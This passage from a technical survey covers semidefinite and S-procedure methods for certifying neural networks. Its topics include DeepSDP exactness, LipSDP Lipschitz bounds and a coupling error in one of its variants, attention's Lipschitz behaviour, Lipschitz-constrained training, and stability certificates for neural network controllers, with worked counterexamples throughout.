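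Azuma and colleagues return to the original problem of bounding the output over a fixed input set. For one neuron with input $x+b$, they prove that DeepSDP is exact if the interval for $x$ is centred at or above $-b$, so that the neuron's input is centred at or above zero. The calculation above shows that a weaker condition is enough for the upper bound to be exact. The lower bound is always exact, because $w\ge0$ and $w\ge x+b$ are among the constraints. For a box of inputs and a diagonal weight matrix, each neuron has its own input, and the problem splits into one-neuron problems.

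The relaxation is not always exact for one hidden layer when the inputs fill a ball, although the same paper states that it is. An interval is a ball in one dimension, and on the interval from $-\tfrac52$ to $\tfrac12$ the relaxation gives $\tfrac9{16}$ when the true maximum is $\tfrac12$. The proof expresses the optimal input vectors in terms of the output vectors, with coefficients that depend on the output vectors. It then projects the output vectors onto the line through $\mathbf e$ but treats the coefficients as unchanged.

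### Tightening the relaxation with products

The lopsided interval also shows how to repair the loss. On it, both $w$ and $\tfrac12-x$ are nonnegative, so their product is nonnegative too. If we add the constraint $-w(\tfrac12-x)\le0$, the correct bound has a certificate:

$$\big(\tfrac12-w\big)-2w\big(\tfrac12-x\big)+2(w^2-xw)=\tfrac12(1-2w)^2 .$$

If we also add the constraint $(x-l)(w-x) \ge 0$, the S-procedure can prove the upper edge of the triangle on any interval, so for a single neuron the semidefinite method is never worse than linear programming.

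In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) add all such products at once, building on a 2022 formulation by Robin Brown and colleagues. That formulation splits the input of each neuron into a positive part $w$ and a negative part $r=w-v$, as in the previous section, and turns every inequality on the inputs into an equation with a nonnegative *slack* variable, such as $\tfrac12-x$. All the variables are then nonnegative, and $wr=0$ for each neuron.

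If we allow only random points whose coordinates are all nonnegative, then $wr$ is never negative, so it must be zero every time if its average is zero. The ReLU constraints therefore hold at every point, not just on average. The linear equations between layers also hold every time if we require the average of their squared errors to be zero. There is therefore no gap when the set of inputs is bounded. The matrices that come from such random points are called *completely positive*, and they have the form $BB^\top$, where $B$ has no negative entries.

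The difficulty is now in the constraint on the matrix, since testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The substitute that takes the least computation, the *doubly nonnegative* relaxation, requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. It is the dual of the substitute for copositive multipliers in the previous section.

In practice the extra constraints tighten the bounds considerably. When Brown and colleagues didn't require the entries to be nonnegative, the relative error of the bounds rose to between $10^2$ and $10^4$. Zhang and colleagues compared the bounds with an exact solver on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. A fast local method for the doubly nonnegative relaxation matched the true value in 95% of cases. When they varied the width and depth, using 100 networks of each size, the plain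 semidefinite bounds became steadily looser as the networks grew. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, although the local method found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's size.

That is much better than the plain relaxation does, but the networks were tiny. The deep ones had four neurons per layer, and all the weights were random. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained networks.

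Lasserre's hierarchy is another way to tighten the relaxation. For a single neuron, order 2 is enough to prove the products above. In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) ask when order 2 is exact for a whole hidden layer with a box of inputs. They first remove the neurons that are always on or always off, then draw a graph that links two of the remaining neurons if they share an input.

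The theorem covers graphs in which each neuron has at most one link, so the problem splits into single neurons and pairs. In each pair, the shared inputs must affect both neurons through the same combination, such as $x_1+2x_2$. Each neuron must also have inputs of its own that can switch it on or off whatever values the shared inputs take. Under these conditions and a further one on the quantity to be bounded, each pair has an order-2 certificate, and the certificates sum to a certificate for the whole layer.

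The guarantee again holds only for a narrow class of networks. In a fully connected layer, every neuron uses every input, so no neuron has inputs of its own and the theorem applies only if at most one neuron can still switch. The theorem suits sparse layers better, but even there most neurons would share inputs with more than one other neuron.

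## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network

A DeepSDP certificate covers one set of inputs, so certifying ten thousand images takes at least ten thousand semidefinite programs. A bound on the network's Lipschitz constant takes one computation and covers every input. If $s(x)$ is the vector of scores for the input $x$, a number $\gamma$ is such a bound when

$$\|s(x)-s(x')\|\le\gamma\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all inputs }x,x'.$$

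Suppose that the network puts $x$ in class $t$, and that $s_t$ exceeds every other score by at least $m$, the *margin*. If the scores change by $\Delta s$, the difference $s_t-s_j$ changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta s\|$, because the vector with 1 in place $t$ and $-1$ in place $j$ has length $\sqrt2$. The class therefore stays the same for every change of input with

$$\|\Delta x\|<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\gamma}.$$

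*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses this test to certify classifiers. With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz bound of $\gamma=10$, the safe radius is 0.14. Once $\gamma$ is known, certifying a new image takes very little computation, because finding its margin requires only one run of the network.

The radius is often smaller than the one a verifier could prove for a particular image, because $\gamma$ has to hold for every pair of inputs, including inputs that look nothing like images. The radius also limits the Euclidean length of the change across all pixels together. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 makes a change of length 2.8, so a radius of 0.14 covers uniform shifts of only 0.005 per pixel.

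### The product of layer norms

The norm $\|W\|$ of a matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. An activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 never increases distances, so the product of the norms of a network's matrices is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this the trivial bound. It is quick to compute, even for large networks.

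The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, with no neuron flattening it on the way. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) generated random networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers and scaled them so that the product was always 1. The semidefinite bounds were below 1 and decreased with depth.

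Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. Exact methods use mixed-integer programming or split the input space, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### LipSDP for one hidden layer

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues called their semidefinite method LipSDP. Take a network $s=C\varphi(Wx+b)+c$ whose activation function has slopes between 0 and 1, and compare two evaluations. The claim is

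$$f=\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|C\Delta w\|^2\ge0,$$

and each neuron satisfies the incremental constraint $\Delta w_i(\Delta w_i-\Delta v_i)\le0$, with $\Delta v=W\Delta x$. If we write the multipliers as $2t_i$ to avoid fractions, the S-procedure asks for $t_i\ge0$ such that

$$\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|C\Delta w\|^2+2\sum_it_i\,\Delta w_i(\Delta w_i-\Delta v_i)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all }\Delta x,\Delta w.$$

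With the $t_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, this is the LMI

$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma^2I&-W^\top T\\-TW&2T-C^\top C\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,$$

and a semidefinite program can minimise $\gamma^2$ over $T$ and $\gamma^2$ together. The bound doesn't depend on the biases $b$ and $c$.

LipSDP is never worse than the product of norms. To see this, give every neuron the same $t=\|C\|^2$ and use the identity

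$$2t\,\Delta w^\top(\Delta w-\Delta v)=t\|\Delta w\|^2+t\|\Delta w-\Delta v\|^2-t\|\Delta v\|^2.$$

The term $t\|\Delta w\|^2$ is at least $\|C\Delta w\|^2$, and for $\gamma=\|C\|\,\|W\|$ the term $\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2$ is at least $t\|\Delta v\|^2$. The improvement comes from letting the multipliers differ from $t$ and from one another.

Consider a network with two neurons,

$$s(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5.$$

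Both of its matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of norms is 2. With $t_1=t_2=1$, LipSDP proves the bound 1:

$$\Delta x^2-(\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2)^2+2\Delta w_1(\Delta w_1-\Delta x)+2\Delta w_2(\Delta w_2-\Delta x)=(\Delta x-\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2)^2.$$

The true constant is about 0.93. No choice of multipliers gives a bound below 1, because the constraints allow $\Delta x=1$, $\Delta w_1=1$, $\Delta w_2=0$, which would need one tanh to be at its steepest while the other is flat. The real network comes close to this at $x=1$, where the second neuron has slope 1 and the first has slope 0.07, but never reaches it.

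### Deeper networks

With $L$ hidden layers, the claim involves only the input and the last hidden layer, and every neuron adds its own constraint:

$$\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|C\Delta w^L\|^2+2\sum_{k=1}^L\sum_it^k_i\,\Delta w^k_i(\Delta w^k_i-\Delta v^k_i)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $\Delta v^k=W_k\Delta w^{k-1}$ and $\Delta w^0=\Delta x$. For slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the product in the sum becomes $(\Delta w^k_i-\alpha\Delta v^k_i)(\Delta w^k_i-\beta\Delta v^k_i)$.

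Using tighter slope limits matters more as depth grows. The LipSDP paper lists slopes of 0 to 1 for the sigmoid function, which is valid but loose. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the maximum is $\tfrac14$. Using $\tfrac14$ instead of 1 divides the bound by 4 for every sigmoid layer, or by 1,024 for five layers.

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on digit classifiers with five hidden layers and more than 97% accuracy. With one multiplier per neuron, it gave smaller upper bounds than the two competing methods that could handle such networks. Using one multiplier per layer was faster but gave looser bounds. For a single layer of 3,000 neurons, the per-neuron version took about 12 minutes and the per-layer version about 8.

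The paper also reports that its bounds nearly equal the true constants. But it compares them with the norm of the matrix product, $\|CW_L\cdots W_1\|$, which it takes to be a lower bound on the true constant. This norm can exceed the true constant, so the conclusion is weaker than it looks. For example, the network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ computes $x$, so its constant is 1, but the product of its matrices is 2.

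LipSDP also returns 2 for this network because its constraints allow $\Delta w=\Delta v$ at every neuron, as if all the activation functions were the identity. No LipSDP bound can therefore be lower than the norm of the product of the weight matrices. When a bound equals this norm, the multipliers are the best possible for these constraints, but the true Lipschitz constant may still be much smaller.

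### The coupling error

The most accurate variant in the paper, LipSDP-Network, had multipliers for pairs of neurons as well. Such coupling is sound in a single evaluation, where the slope restriction applies to the chord between the two neurons' points. LipSDP-Network applied the same inequality to differences between two evaluations:

$$(\Delta w_i-\Delta w_j)\big(\Delta w_i-\Delta w_j-(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)\big)\le0.$$

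Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this inequality is false in general. Their counterexample is the tanh network above. Both of its neurons have $\Delta v=\Delta x$, so the inequality reduces to $(\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2)^2\le0$, which would mean that the output never changes. With a multiplier of 1, the supposed certificate is

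$$\gamma^2\Delta x^2-(\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2)^2+(\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2)^2=\gamma^2\Delta x^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

This holds for every $\gamma>0$, so the program accepts any positive bound, however small. Yet the output falls from 1.02 at $x=0$ to 0.46 at $x=1$. (Pauli and colleagues put the true constant at about 1 rather than 0.93, because the network closely follows a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$.)

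The mistake lies in one step of the proof. For a neuron that starts at $v_i$, the change in output is a function of the change in input,

$$\delta\ \mapsto\ \varphi(v_i+\delta)-\varphi(v_i).$$

This function has the same slope limits as $\varphi$, so the constraints for single neurons are valid. But it depends on $v_i$, and the proof treats it as one function shared by all neurons. If two neurons have different starting points, their differences lie on different curves, and a line between points on different curves can have any slope.

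Pauli and colleagues also checked the inequality directly for two ReLU neurons. The neurons' inputs move from $(-1.5,0)$ to $(0,1)$, so $\Delta v=(1.5,1)$ and $\Delta w=(0,1)$. The left side is then $(-1)(-1-0.5)=1.5$, but the inequality requires it to be at most zero. The paper multiplies the left side by $-2$, so its result should be $-3$. The preprint gives $-2$, which would be correct if the first input started at $-1$ instead of $-1.5$, but either number disproves the inequality.

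Keeping $T$ diagonal fixes the error, and all the bounds derived above do so. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) note the error in the published version of LipSDP, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) states the method with diagonal multipliers only. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still allows coupling between nearby neurons, but the corrected theorem covers only its diagonal case. The error does not affect DeepSDP's coupling, because that coupling concerns a single evaluation.

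Valid constraints can couple neurons across two evaluations, but for ReLU they can't be derived from the shared activation function alone. For any $\Delta v_i$, a suitable starting point makes $\Delta w_i$ any number between 0 and $\Delta v_i$, whatever the other neurons do. A valid constraint has to use something else, such as the signs of products. The two-neuron constraint of Vahedi Noori and colleagues does this, and so does their complete set of incremental constraints, which can give smaller upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant than LipSDP.

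In the tanh example, the solver worked correctly and the final matrix was positive semidefinite. Checking that matrix confirms only that the claim follows from the constraints. Whether the network satisfies the constraints needs a separate proof, and an error there can make the certificate worthless without showing up in the numerical results. A simple safeguard is to run the network on pairs of inputs. For any pair, the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. In the tanh example, the inputs 0 and 1 give a ratio of 0.56, so any claimed upper bound below 0.56 is false.

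### Local bounds

A network can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others, so a bound for a limited region can be much lower than the global one. If we know the range of each neuron's input in the region, we can replace the slope limits 0 and 1 with tighter ones. For the tanh network with $|x|\le0.2$, both neurons have slopes between 0.305 and 0.559. The same multipliers, $t_1=t_2=1$, then prove the bound $0.559-0.305=0.254$, about a quarter of the global bound. This bound is exact because at $x=0.2$ one neuron has the largest slope and the other has the smallest.

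*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) obtains the ranges in a deep network by working through the layers in order and using Lipschitz bounds for the individual neurons of each layer. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) gives an earlier semidefinite approach to local bounds.

Ebihara and colleagues fix one of the two inputs, $x_0$, and bound the largest change in output over the ball $\|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon$. They call this change the local Lipschitz constant, although it is a distance, not a ratio. Because $s_0=s(x_0)$ is known, only one evaluation of the network varies, so all the single-evaluation constraints for ReLU are available again, including the coupling constraints. The claim to prove is $D^2-\|s-s_0\|^2\ge0$, and the input constraint is $\|x-x_0\|^2-\varepsilon^2\le0$.

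The rank-one test for exactness applies here too. If the dual solution passes, it also contains a worst-case input, whose output moves by exactly $D$.

The test succeeded for an image of a 2 on a 500-neuron digit classifier, reduced to the 26 neurons that can switch. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound on the change in output was 0.1416, and the image recovered from the dual solution changed the output by exactly that amount. The two highest scores differ by 0.2101, so the output must change by at least $0.2101/\sqrt2 = 0.1485$ to alter the label. The bound is smaller than this, so no change to the image of length 0.1 or less can alter the label. The computation took 38 minutes for this one image, and a change of length 0.1 is only 1% of the image's length.

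### Convolutions, pooling and skip connections

Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers. Applying a small filter across an image is a linear map, so we could write it as one large matrix and apply LipSDP. When Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer tried this on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, only their smallest network, with two layers and eight channels, fit in memory.

Their alternative treats the image as a signal and the filter as a linear dynamical system that moves across it, with horizontal and vertical position acting as time. A Lyapunov-like inequality then bounds how much the filter can amplify a difference between two images. The size of the LMI depends on the filter and the number of channels but not on the image size. The method loses some accuracy because it uses the same matrix at every position and treats the image as if it had no borders.

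Other kinds of layer fit the same scheme. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, never increases distances if the windows don't overlap. A residual layer adds its input to its output, and here LMIs avoid an obvious waste. The layer $x-\max(0,x)$ equals $\min(0,x)$, whose constant is 1. Adding the constants of the two terms gives 2, but a multiplier with $t=1$ proves the correct bound:

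$$\Delta x^2-(\Delta x-\Delta w)^2+2\Delta w(\Delta w-\Delta x)=\Delta w^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

Pauli and colleagues found the largest benefit on an 18-layer residual network with fully connected layers, where the bound came very close to the largest ratio they could find by experiment. Their two largest convolutional networks still exceeded the laptop's memory, so they split each one into parts and multiplied the parts' bounds. This loses some of the advantage over the product of norms.

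### Training with a bound

Ordinary training doesn't keep the Lipschitz constant small, so a bound computed afterwards may be too high to certify much. We can instead impose the bound during training, but then the weights become unknowns and the LMI contains the product $TW$ of two unknowns. Pauli, Koch and colleagues fix $T$, for example at its optimal value for a network trained without the bound. For one hidden layer, the condition can then be written as

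$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma^2I&-W^\top T&0\\-TW&2T&C^\top\\0&C&I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,$$

which is linear in $\gamma^2$, $W$ and $C$. The algorithm keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient steps adjust one copy to fit the data, a semidefinite program keeps the other inside the LMI, and a penalty pulls the two together. If we fix $\gamma$ in advance, the second copy satisfies the bound at every stage of training.

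ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, remove the need to fix $T$. Their method, Lip-Loop, changes variables so that the LMI is convex in the transformed weights and the multipliers together. The equation that links the new variables to the original weights is still not convex, so training may end in a local optimum. The table shows their results on handwritten digits.

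| Training method | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 140.6 |
| Penalty on large weights | 90.4% | 15.3 |
| LMI with fixed $T$ | 96.3% | 13.2 |
| Lip-Loop | 97.1% | 9.8 |

The bound fell by a factor of 14 with no loss of accuracy, but the safe radius does not necessarily grow by the same factor. Dividing all of a network's scores by 14 would divide both the bound and the margins by 14, leaving every radius unchanged. The share of test images certified at a given radius would be a better measure.

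For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues propose a faster method that limits each layer's norm separately, so it controls only the product of norms. They justify this with a theorem stating that LipSDP and the product of norms give the same value. The tanh network is a counterexample, since LipSDP gives 1 and the product gives 2. The method also checks each matrix only along a few random directions, so the limit on its norm holds at best with high probability. Computing the norms after training would remove that doubt and take little computation. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the reported Lipschitz bound is about 65,000 at 63% accuracy. Even a margin of 10 would give a safe radius of only 0.0001.

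*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) makes the whole training problem convex for networks with one hidden layer by restricting which neurons are on for which inputs and fixing the signs of the output weights. It also takes some quantities from a previously trained network, because choosing them poorly can leave the constraints with no solution.

Another approach is to build layers that satisfy the bound for any parameter values. If $B^\top=-B$, the matrix $(I+\tfrac12B)(I-\tfrac12B)^{-1}$ is orthogonal and so preserves lengths. Training can therefore adjust $B$ freely as long as $B^\top=-B$ still holds. Luo and colleagues review this and other ways to produce orthogonal matrices.

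The incremental constraint leads to more flexible layers, which Alexandre Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023. Take

$$y=x-2WT^{-1}\varphi(W^\top x+b),$$

where $T$ is a positive diagonal matrix with $T\succeq W^\top W$. Setting each diagonal entry to the sum of the absolute values in the same row of $W^\top W$ is enough, provided no column of $W$ is zero. Then, with $\Delta v=W^\top\Delta x$,

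$$\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2\ \ge\ 4\sum_i\frac{\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i)}{T_{ii}}\ \ge\ 0.$$

The layer never increases distances, and neither does any stack of such layers. Training doesn't require solving a semidefinite program because the multipliers $1/T_{ii}$ are part of the layer's formula.

### Attention

Language models rely on attention, and the standard form has no global Lipschitz constant. Each *token*, a word or part of a word, is a vector $x_i$. Attention replaces it with a weighted average of all the tokens, with larger weights for those whose dot product with $x_i$ is larger. In the simplest case the tokens are single numbers and the output for the first one is

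$$y_1=\frac{\sum_je^{x_1x_j}x_j}{\sum_je^{x_1x_j}}.$$

Take three tokens with values $0$, $a$ and $-a$. The weights are equal and $y_1=0$. If we now vary $x_1$, the slope of $y_1$ at this point is

$$\frac{1+2a^2}3,$$

which grows without limit as $a$ does. For $a=10$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 5.8.

The problem comes from the dot products, not from the *softmax* function that turns them into weights. When the other tokens are large, a small change in $x_1$ changes the dot products a lot, and the resulting shift in weights moves the average between values that are far apart. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is $\tfrac12$, where earlier work had used 1.

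On a bounded set of tokens the constant is finite. In practice the dot products compare a *query* vector $q$ with *key* vectors and are divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers in a key. The output averages a third set of vectors, the *values*. If the keys and values stay fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to $q$ is the covariance of values and keys under the attention weights, divided by $\sqrt d$. With keys of length at most $R_k$ and values of length at most $R_v$, this gives

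$$\|\Delta y\|\ \le\ \frac{R_kR_v}{\sqrt d}\,\|\Delta q\|.$$

When the keys and values change too, they add further terms, which are also bounded as long as the tokens are.

Many language models rescale each token just before attention, which keeps the tokens in a bounded set. But the rescaling divides by the spread of the token's entries, so it can amplify small differences when the entries are almost equal. A small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator limits the amplification to a factor of about $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, or 316 for the common choice $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. Rescaling followed by attention therefore has a finite global Lipschitz constant, but the bound we can prove this way may be too large to certify anything.

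Changing the attention formula is another option. In 2021 Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant and proposed weights that depend on the distance between tokens. This version has a global constant if queries and keys use the same matrix. In the example with three tokens, the distant tokens would get weights proportional to $e^{-a^2}$, which shrink much faster than $a^2$ grows.

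## Neural networks as controllers

The certificates for classifiers cover one evaluation of a network, or two side by side. When a network controls a machine, each output changes the machine's state and therefore the network's next input, so a small error can grow from step to step. To prove that the machine settles into a steady state, we combine the two uses of the S-procedure by treating the network's activation functions as the nonlinear components of a feedback loop.

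Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, start with a linear *plant*, the control engineers' word for the machine:

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t).$$

The network reads the state $x$ and returns the control $u$. Suppose that its biases are zero, so that the loop can rest at $x=0$. (For other rest points, we measure every quantity from its value at rest.) If $v$ and $w$ list the inputs and outputs of all the neurons, then

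$$v=N_xx+N_ww,\qquad u=N_uw,\qquad w_i=\varphi(v_i),$$

where the matrices contain the network's weights. This is Lur'e's problem in discrete time, with one nonlinear component per neuron.

### The stability condition

As in the circle criterion, we look for a quadratic Lyapunov function $V(x)=x^\top Px$ with $P\succ0$. The claim is that $V$ falls at every step, and each neuron contributes a sector condition with slopes $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. The S-procedure asks for multipliers $y_i\ge0$ such that

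$$x^\top Px-(Ax+BN_uw)^\top P(Ax+BN_uw)+\sum_iy_i(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(w_i-\beta_iv_i)>0$$

for all $(x,w)\ne0$. Since $v$ is linear in $x$ and $w$, this is an LMI in $P$ and the $y_i$.

For tanh neurons with the global sector from 0 to 1, the LMI has no solution if the plant is unstable on its own. The sector allows $w=0$ for any input, and the LMI then requires $x^\top Px>(Ax)^\top P(Ax)$, which means that the plant would return to rest with the controller switched off. If the plant has a growing mode, no method can prove that every starting state returns to rest, because tanh outputs are bounded and the controller can't overcome the growth far from rest. It is therefore more useful to ask which starting states do return to rest. The set of these states is called the *region of attraction*.

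Near rest we can use tighter constraints. If $|v_i|\le\bar v_i$, the slope $\tanh(v_i)/v_i$ is at least $\alpha_i=\tanh(\bar v_i)/\bar v_i$, which is positive, so the constraints no longer allow a controller that does nothing. Restricting the range doesn't tighten the constraints for a ReLU neuron whose input is zero at rest, because its slope is 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other, however small the interval. A ReLU neuron whose bias makes its input nonzero at rest is exactly linear near rest.

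### Keeping the state where the constraints hold

The local constraints are valid only while the neurons' inputs stay within their limits, so the proof needs a second condition. Yin and colleagues choose limits for the first layer and pass the intervals forward to get limits for the later layers. The first layer's inputs are $W_ix$, where $W_i$ is a row of the first weight matrix. We need $|W_ix|\le\bar v_i$ throughout the ellipsoid $x^\top Px\le1$. This is an implication with one constraint, so by the S-lemma it holds exactly when some $y\ge0$ gives

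$$\bar v_i^2-(W_ix)^2+y\,(x^\top Px-1)\ge0\quad\text{for every }x.$$

At $x=0$ this condition requires $y\le\bar v_i^2$. The best choice is the largest permitted value, $y=\bar v_i^2$, which reduces the condition to $\bar v_i^2P-W_i^\top W_i\succeq0$, another LMI in $P$.

Together, the two conditions imply that the ellipsoid lies inside the region of attraction. If the state is in the ellipsoid, the first layer's inputs are within their limits, so the local constraints hold and $V$ falls. The next state is therefore also in the ellipsoid, and the same argument applies at each later step. The semidefinite program minimises the trace of $P$ to make the ellipsoid large.

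Small limits $\bar v_i$ give tight sectors but confine the ellipsoid to a small region, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values.

Take the plant $x(t+1)=1.5x(t)+u(t)$ with the one-neuron controller $u=-\tanh(x)$. For $|x|\le1.5$, the neuron lies in the sector from 0.6 to 1, and the multiplier 2.5 proves that $V=x^2$ falls:

$$x^2-(1.5x-w)^2+2.5\,(w-0.6x)(w-x)=\big(\tfrac12x-w\big)^2+\tfrac12w^2.$$

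So the state returns to rest from every start with $|x|\le1.5$. A certificate exists as long as the lower slope exceeds 0.5, which holds for limits on $|x|$ below 1.915. At $x=1.915$ the controller exactly cancels the growth, and beyond that point the state diverges, so in this example the method finds the whole region of attraction. With more state variables, it usually misses part of the region, because the true region is rarely an ellipsoid.

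### A car in its lane

Yin and colleagues apply the method to a network that keeps a car in its lane at 28 metres per second. The state is the car's distance from the lane edge, its angle to the road and the rates of change of both. The network has two layers of 32 tanh neurons and was trained by trial and error in simulation. The steering saturates at 30 degrees, and an unknown linear component with gain at most 0.1 adds an error to the steering.

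With first-layer limits of 0.6, the local sectors alone certify an ellipsoid. Adding a constraint that links each neuron's values at consecutive steps, a special case of the Zames–Falb multiplier, makes the ellipsoid's volume about 1.9 times as large. (The paper calls the determinant of the inverse matrix, which rises from $3.2\times10^5$ to $1.1\times10^6$, proportional to the volume, but the volume is proportional to its square root.) The largest limit for which a certificate exists also rises, from 0.67 to 1.4. But the Lyapunov function then needs an extra state for each of the 64 neurons. The paper doesn't compare either ellipsoid with the car's true region of attraction.

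### Bounding the states step by step

Sometimes it is enough to know which states the system can reach over the next few seconds. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) applies the DeepSDP condition to the next state $Ax+Bu$ instead of the network's output. This gives a set containing every state the loop can reach in one step, which then serves as the input set for the next step. Two additional ReLU layers represent the limits on the control input exactly.

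In one example, a ReLU network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons controls a plant with a position and a velocity. The proof shows that from every start with position between 2.5 and 3 and velocity between $-0.25$ and $0.25$, the plant stays within its limits and, after six steps, has position and velocity both within 0.25 of zero. A second example covers one second of a quadrotor's flight in ten steps.

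The method needs no Lyapunov function, but errors accumulate because each step starts from a set that is already too large. Suppose a plant only rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step. If we start with an upright square and enclose each rotated square in a new upright one, the width grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per step and is 32 times too large after ten steps. A regular octagon centered at the origin would not grow, because the rotation maps it onto itself. Hu and colleagues bound the states of their first example in the eight directions of such an octagon.

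*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the semidefinite program with a linear one, which scales better, and splits the starting set into parts to recover accuracy. With either program, a proof for six steps does not cover the seventh.

### A network that imitates a predictive controller

A step-by-step bound becomes permanent if the set after one step lies inside the set before it. The state can then never leave, and engineers call such a set *invariant*. The DeepSDP paper looks for one in the loop

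$$x_1(t+1)=1.2\,\big(x_1(t)+x_2(t)\big)+u(t),\qquad x_2(t+1)=1.2\,x_2(t)+0.5\,u(t),\qquad|u(t)|\le1,$$

where both coordinates of the state must stay between $-5$ and 5. A *predictive controller* plans several moves ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. To avoid that computation, Fazlyab and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 32 and 16 hidden neurons to imitate it, using 6,284 sample states. The network copies the controller only approximately, so it doesn't inherit the controller's guarantee that the state stays within its limits.

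The largest square $|x_1|,|x_2|\le\varepsilon$ proved invariant by using DeepSDP to bound the next state has $\varepsilon=0.65$. This square covers less than 2% of the permitted area, but the S-procedure accounts for little of the shortfall. From the corner $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$, the next value of $x_1$ is $2.4\varepsilon+u$, which is at least $2.4\varepsilon-1$ because $u\ge-1$. It can be at most $\varepsilon$ only if $\varepsilon\le1/1.4\approx0.71$, so no controller with this limit on $u$ could make a much larger square invariant.

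The limit of 5 is also a poor benchmark. If $x_2>2.5$, then even under full braking the next value is $1.2x_2-0.5>x_2$, so $x_2$ keeps growing until it exceeds 5. At least half of the permitted square is therefore unsafe under any controller.

The true safe region of this network contains the small square and may be much larger. An invariant set of another shape could extend further, and a state outside the square is safe if its path leads into the square without breaking a limit. The result shows only that the state stays in the square, whereas the Lyapunov condition of Yin and colleagues would prove that the state returns to rest.

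### Training controllers that satisfy the condition

Ordinary training may produce a controller for which no certificate exists. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, build the LMI into the training. Their controller is a *recurrent equilibrium network*, whose neurons satisfy

$$w=\varphi(Cz+Dw+Em),$$

where $m$ contains the measurements and $z$ is a memory that the controller updates over time. The outputs $w$ appear on both sides, so computing them means solving an equation. An ordinary layered network is the case in which $D$ only passes values from earlier layers to later ones. Like the plant, this controller is a linear system joined to simple nonlinear components, so the whole loop has that form too.

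After each training step, a semidefinite program checks whether the new controller has a certificate. If it doesn't, two more programs search for a certified controller close to it, using a change of variables that makes the search convex.

On an inverted pendulum, the trained controller needed about a tenth of the control effort of a linear controller with the same stability guarantee. The reward penalised only effort, so only the LMI required the controller to keep the pendulum up. Networks trained without the guarantee used even less effort, because they learned to output zero and let the pendulum fall.

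These controllers use the global sector from 0 to 1, which still allows every neuron to output zero. They also have a linear path from measurements to control, and a certificate can exist for an unstable plant only if that path stabilises the plant by itself. The neurons can then improve the linear controller's performance.

The method scales poorly to larger systems and networks. The computation needed to search for a nearby certified controller grows with the sixth power of the number of states and neurons, so doubling both multiplies it by 64. The main experiments used 16 neurons. With 32, training became unstable and the average cost on the pendulum rose from 0.05 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1.

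Several newer methods reduce this burden or extend the range of plants:

- Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, leave the LMI out of the training loop. They check the finished controller and retrain it if the check fails. They also prove that, for one unstable plant with hard limits on the control, such a network achieves a lower long-run cost than any linear controller that respects the limits.
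- *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a first training stage guided by sample points, so that large recurrent controllers need fewer semidefinite programs afterwards.
- *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses local incremental constraints to design controllers for plants in which the control multiplies the state.
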